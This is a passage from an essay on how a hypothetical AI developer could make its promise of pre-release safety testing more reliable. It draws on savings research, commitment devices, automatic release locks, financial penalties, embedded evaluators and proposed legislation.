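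Larkspur trains its model and writes the questions, so it could get a reassuring answer without anyone intending it. Models from several competing developers would make a better panel, especially if Larkspur checked them against old promises that were not in their training data. Even so, they shouldn't replace people who can interview staff and who don't take instructions from Larkspur.

### When the forecast is low

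Larkspur's official forecast gives it roughly a one in three chance of breaking its promise of eight weeks of tests. The company would do better to make this promise more likely to hold than to replace it with a weaker one. If its managers were 95% certain to complete four weeks of tests, promising four weeks would mislead fewer people but would probably produce less testing. Even if a broken promise means no tests at all, a 65% chance of eight weeks gives an average of 5.2 weeks, while a 95% chance of four weeks gives 3.8.

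People tend to undervalue this kind of help. *Students need help to save money, but don't always know it* (2010), a release about work by Koehler, White and John, describes students who set a savings goal at the start of a term of paid work. On average, they estimated their chance of reaching it at about 85%, and 65% later said that they had. Some students joined a programme that required them to track their savings and report their progress every two weeks, and this raised their chance of success by about ten percentage points.

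Most students predicted that the programme would do nothing for them. In a second study, the researchers offered places in it to other students, who could pay out of the $8 they were earning for taking part in the study. These students typically would pay no more than $1, and the most common offer was nothing, although their savings goals averaged about $5,000. Yet according to Dunning, students thought the programme would raise other people's chances by 17 points, somewhat more than it really did.

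The students reported their own results, so those who had to send in progress reports may have felt more pressure to say they had succeeded. Saving for next term is also very different from holding back a product. But the reason the students gave so little for the programme could easily apply to a developer. If Larkspur's leaders are 95% sure of themselves, they will think any safeguard can add at most five percentage points to their chance of success, and so isn't worth much trouble. If they are 65% sure, it could add up to 35.

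Optimism doesn't always do harm. The Conversation gives the example of someone who buys a treadmill expecting to use it every day and uses it every other day, which may be better than never buying it. An overconfident developer may likewise do more testing than a developer that made no promise. Optimism becomes harmful when it leads people to turn down help or when others rely on the forecast.

The easiest aid is a detailed schedule. A blog post from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, recommends that people commit to doing parts of a task on particular dates, because the commitment makes them more likely to follow through. Larkspur could set a date for each week of tests and report to its board every fortnight, much as the students did. Somebody would then have to report any skipped test, which is harder than letting a deadline slip.

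Larkspur could also change what happens if nobody acts. The Conversation notes that people save more readily for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically. A developer could build its release system so that a model stays locked until an outside evaluator confirms the tests are complete. Its managers could still override the lock, but doing so would take a deliberate decision and leave a record.

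Larkspur would lose little by giving in, so a determined chief executive could ignore all of this. A commitment device with a large enough financial penalty would be harder to ignore. Suppose Larkspur would earn an extra $400 million by releasing two months early, and has agreed to forfeit $500 million if it does. If there is only an even chance that anyone will collect the penalty, the expected cost is $250 million and Larkspur still gains by breaking its word. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million to remove the temptation. Boeing's experience suggests that a developer should choose a collector with no reason to be lenient, and should settle in advance what counts as a breach.

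Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but do not answer to it, could make a breach more likely to be discovered. They could see a test being shortened as it happened, which outsiders almost never can. If managers behave more carefully when watched, as the students who marked their own quizzes did, the evaluators' presence might help even if they never reported anything. Amodei wants developers to give such evaluators access like that of employees. He writes that Anthropic voluntarily committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

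The evaluators could also judge Larkspur's question and supply some of the outside forecasts, preferably with a different person doing each. If Larkspur can end their contract or stop them from publishing, they may become as cautious as the employees who feared losing their influence. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to judge the company by its good intentions, as its own staff do. Fixed terms, outside funding and a right to publish would make them more useful.

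Legal duties have an advantage over anything Larkspur can arrange alone, because they bind its rivals too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if Larkspur cut short tests that its framework includes, it could break the law as well as a promise. But a company that expected to give in to pressure could write a vaguer framework, or remove the promise before a rival's launch. That would still count as a failure under Larkspur's dated question, even if it was legal.

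Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, slow the whole frontier of AI development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If every developer had to complete the same tests, a rival could not get ahead by skipping them, and the pressure in Larkspur's question would be weaker. Developers might accept such rules even if they thought only their rivals needed them. The students in the savings study, like the trainee doctors asked about drug-company gifts, saw more need for outside help in others than in themselves.

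Whatever Larkspur chooses, it should ask its outside forecasters the same question again with the new arrangement in place. If their average rises from 70% to 90%, the arrangement is probably worth having. If the average hardly moves, the forecasters have seen a way around the arrangement, and Larkspur should ask them what it is before a rival's launch gives Larkspur's managers a reason to look for one.
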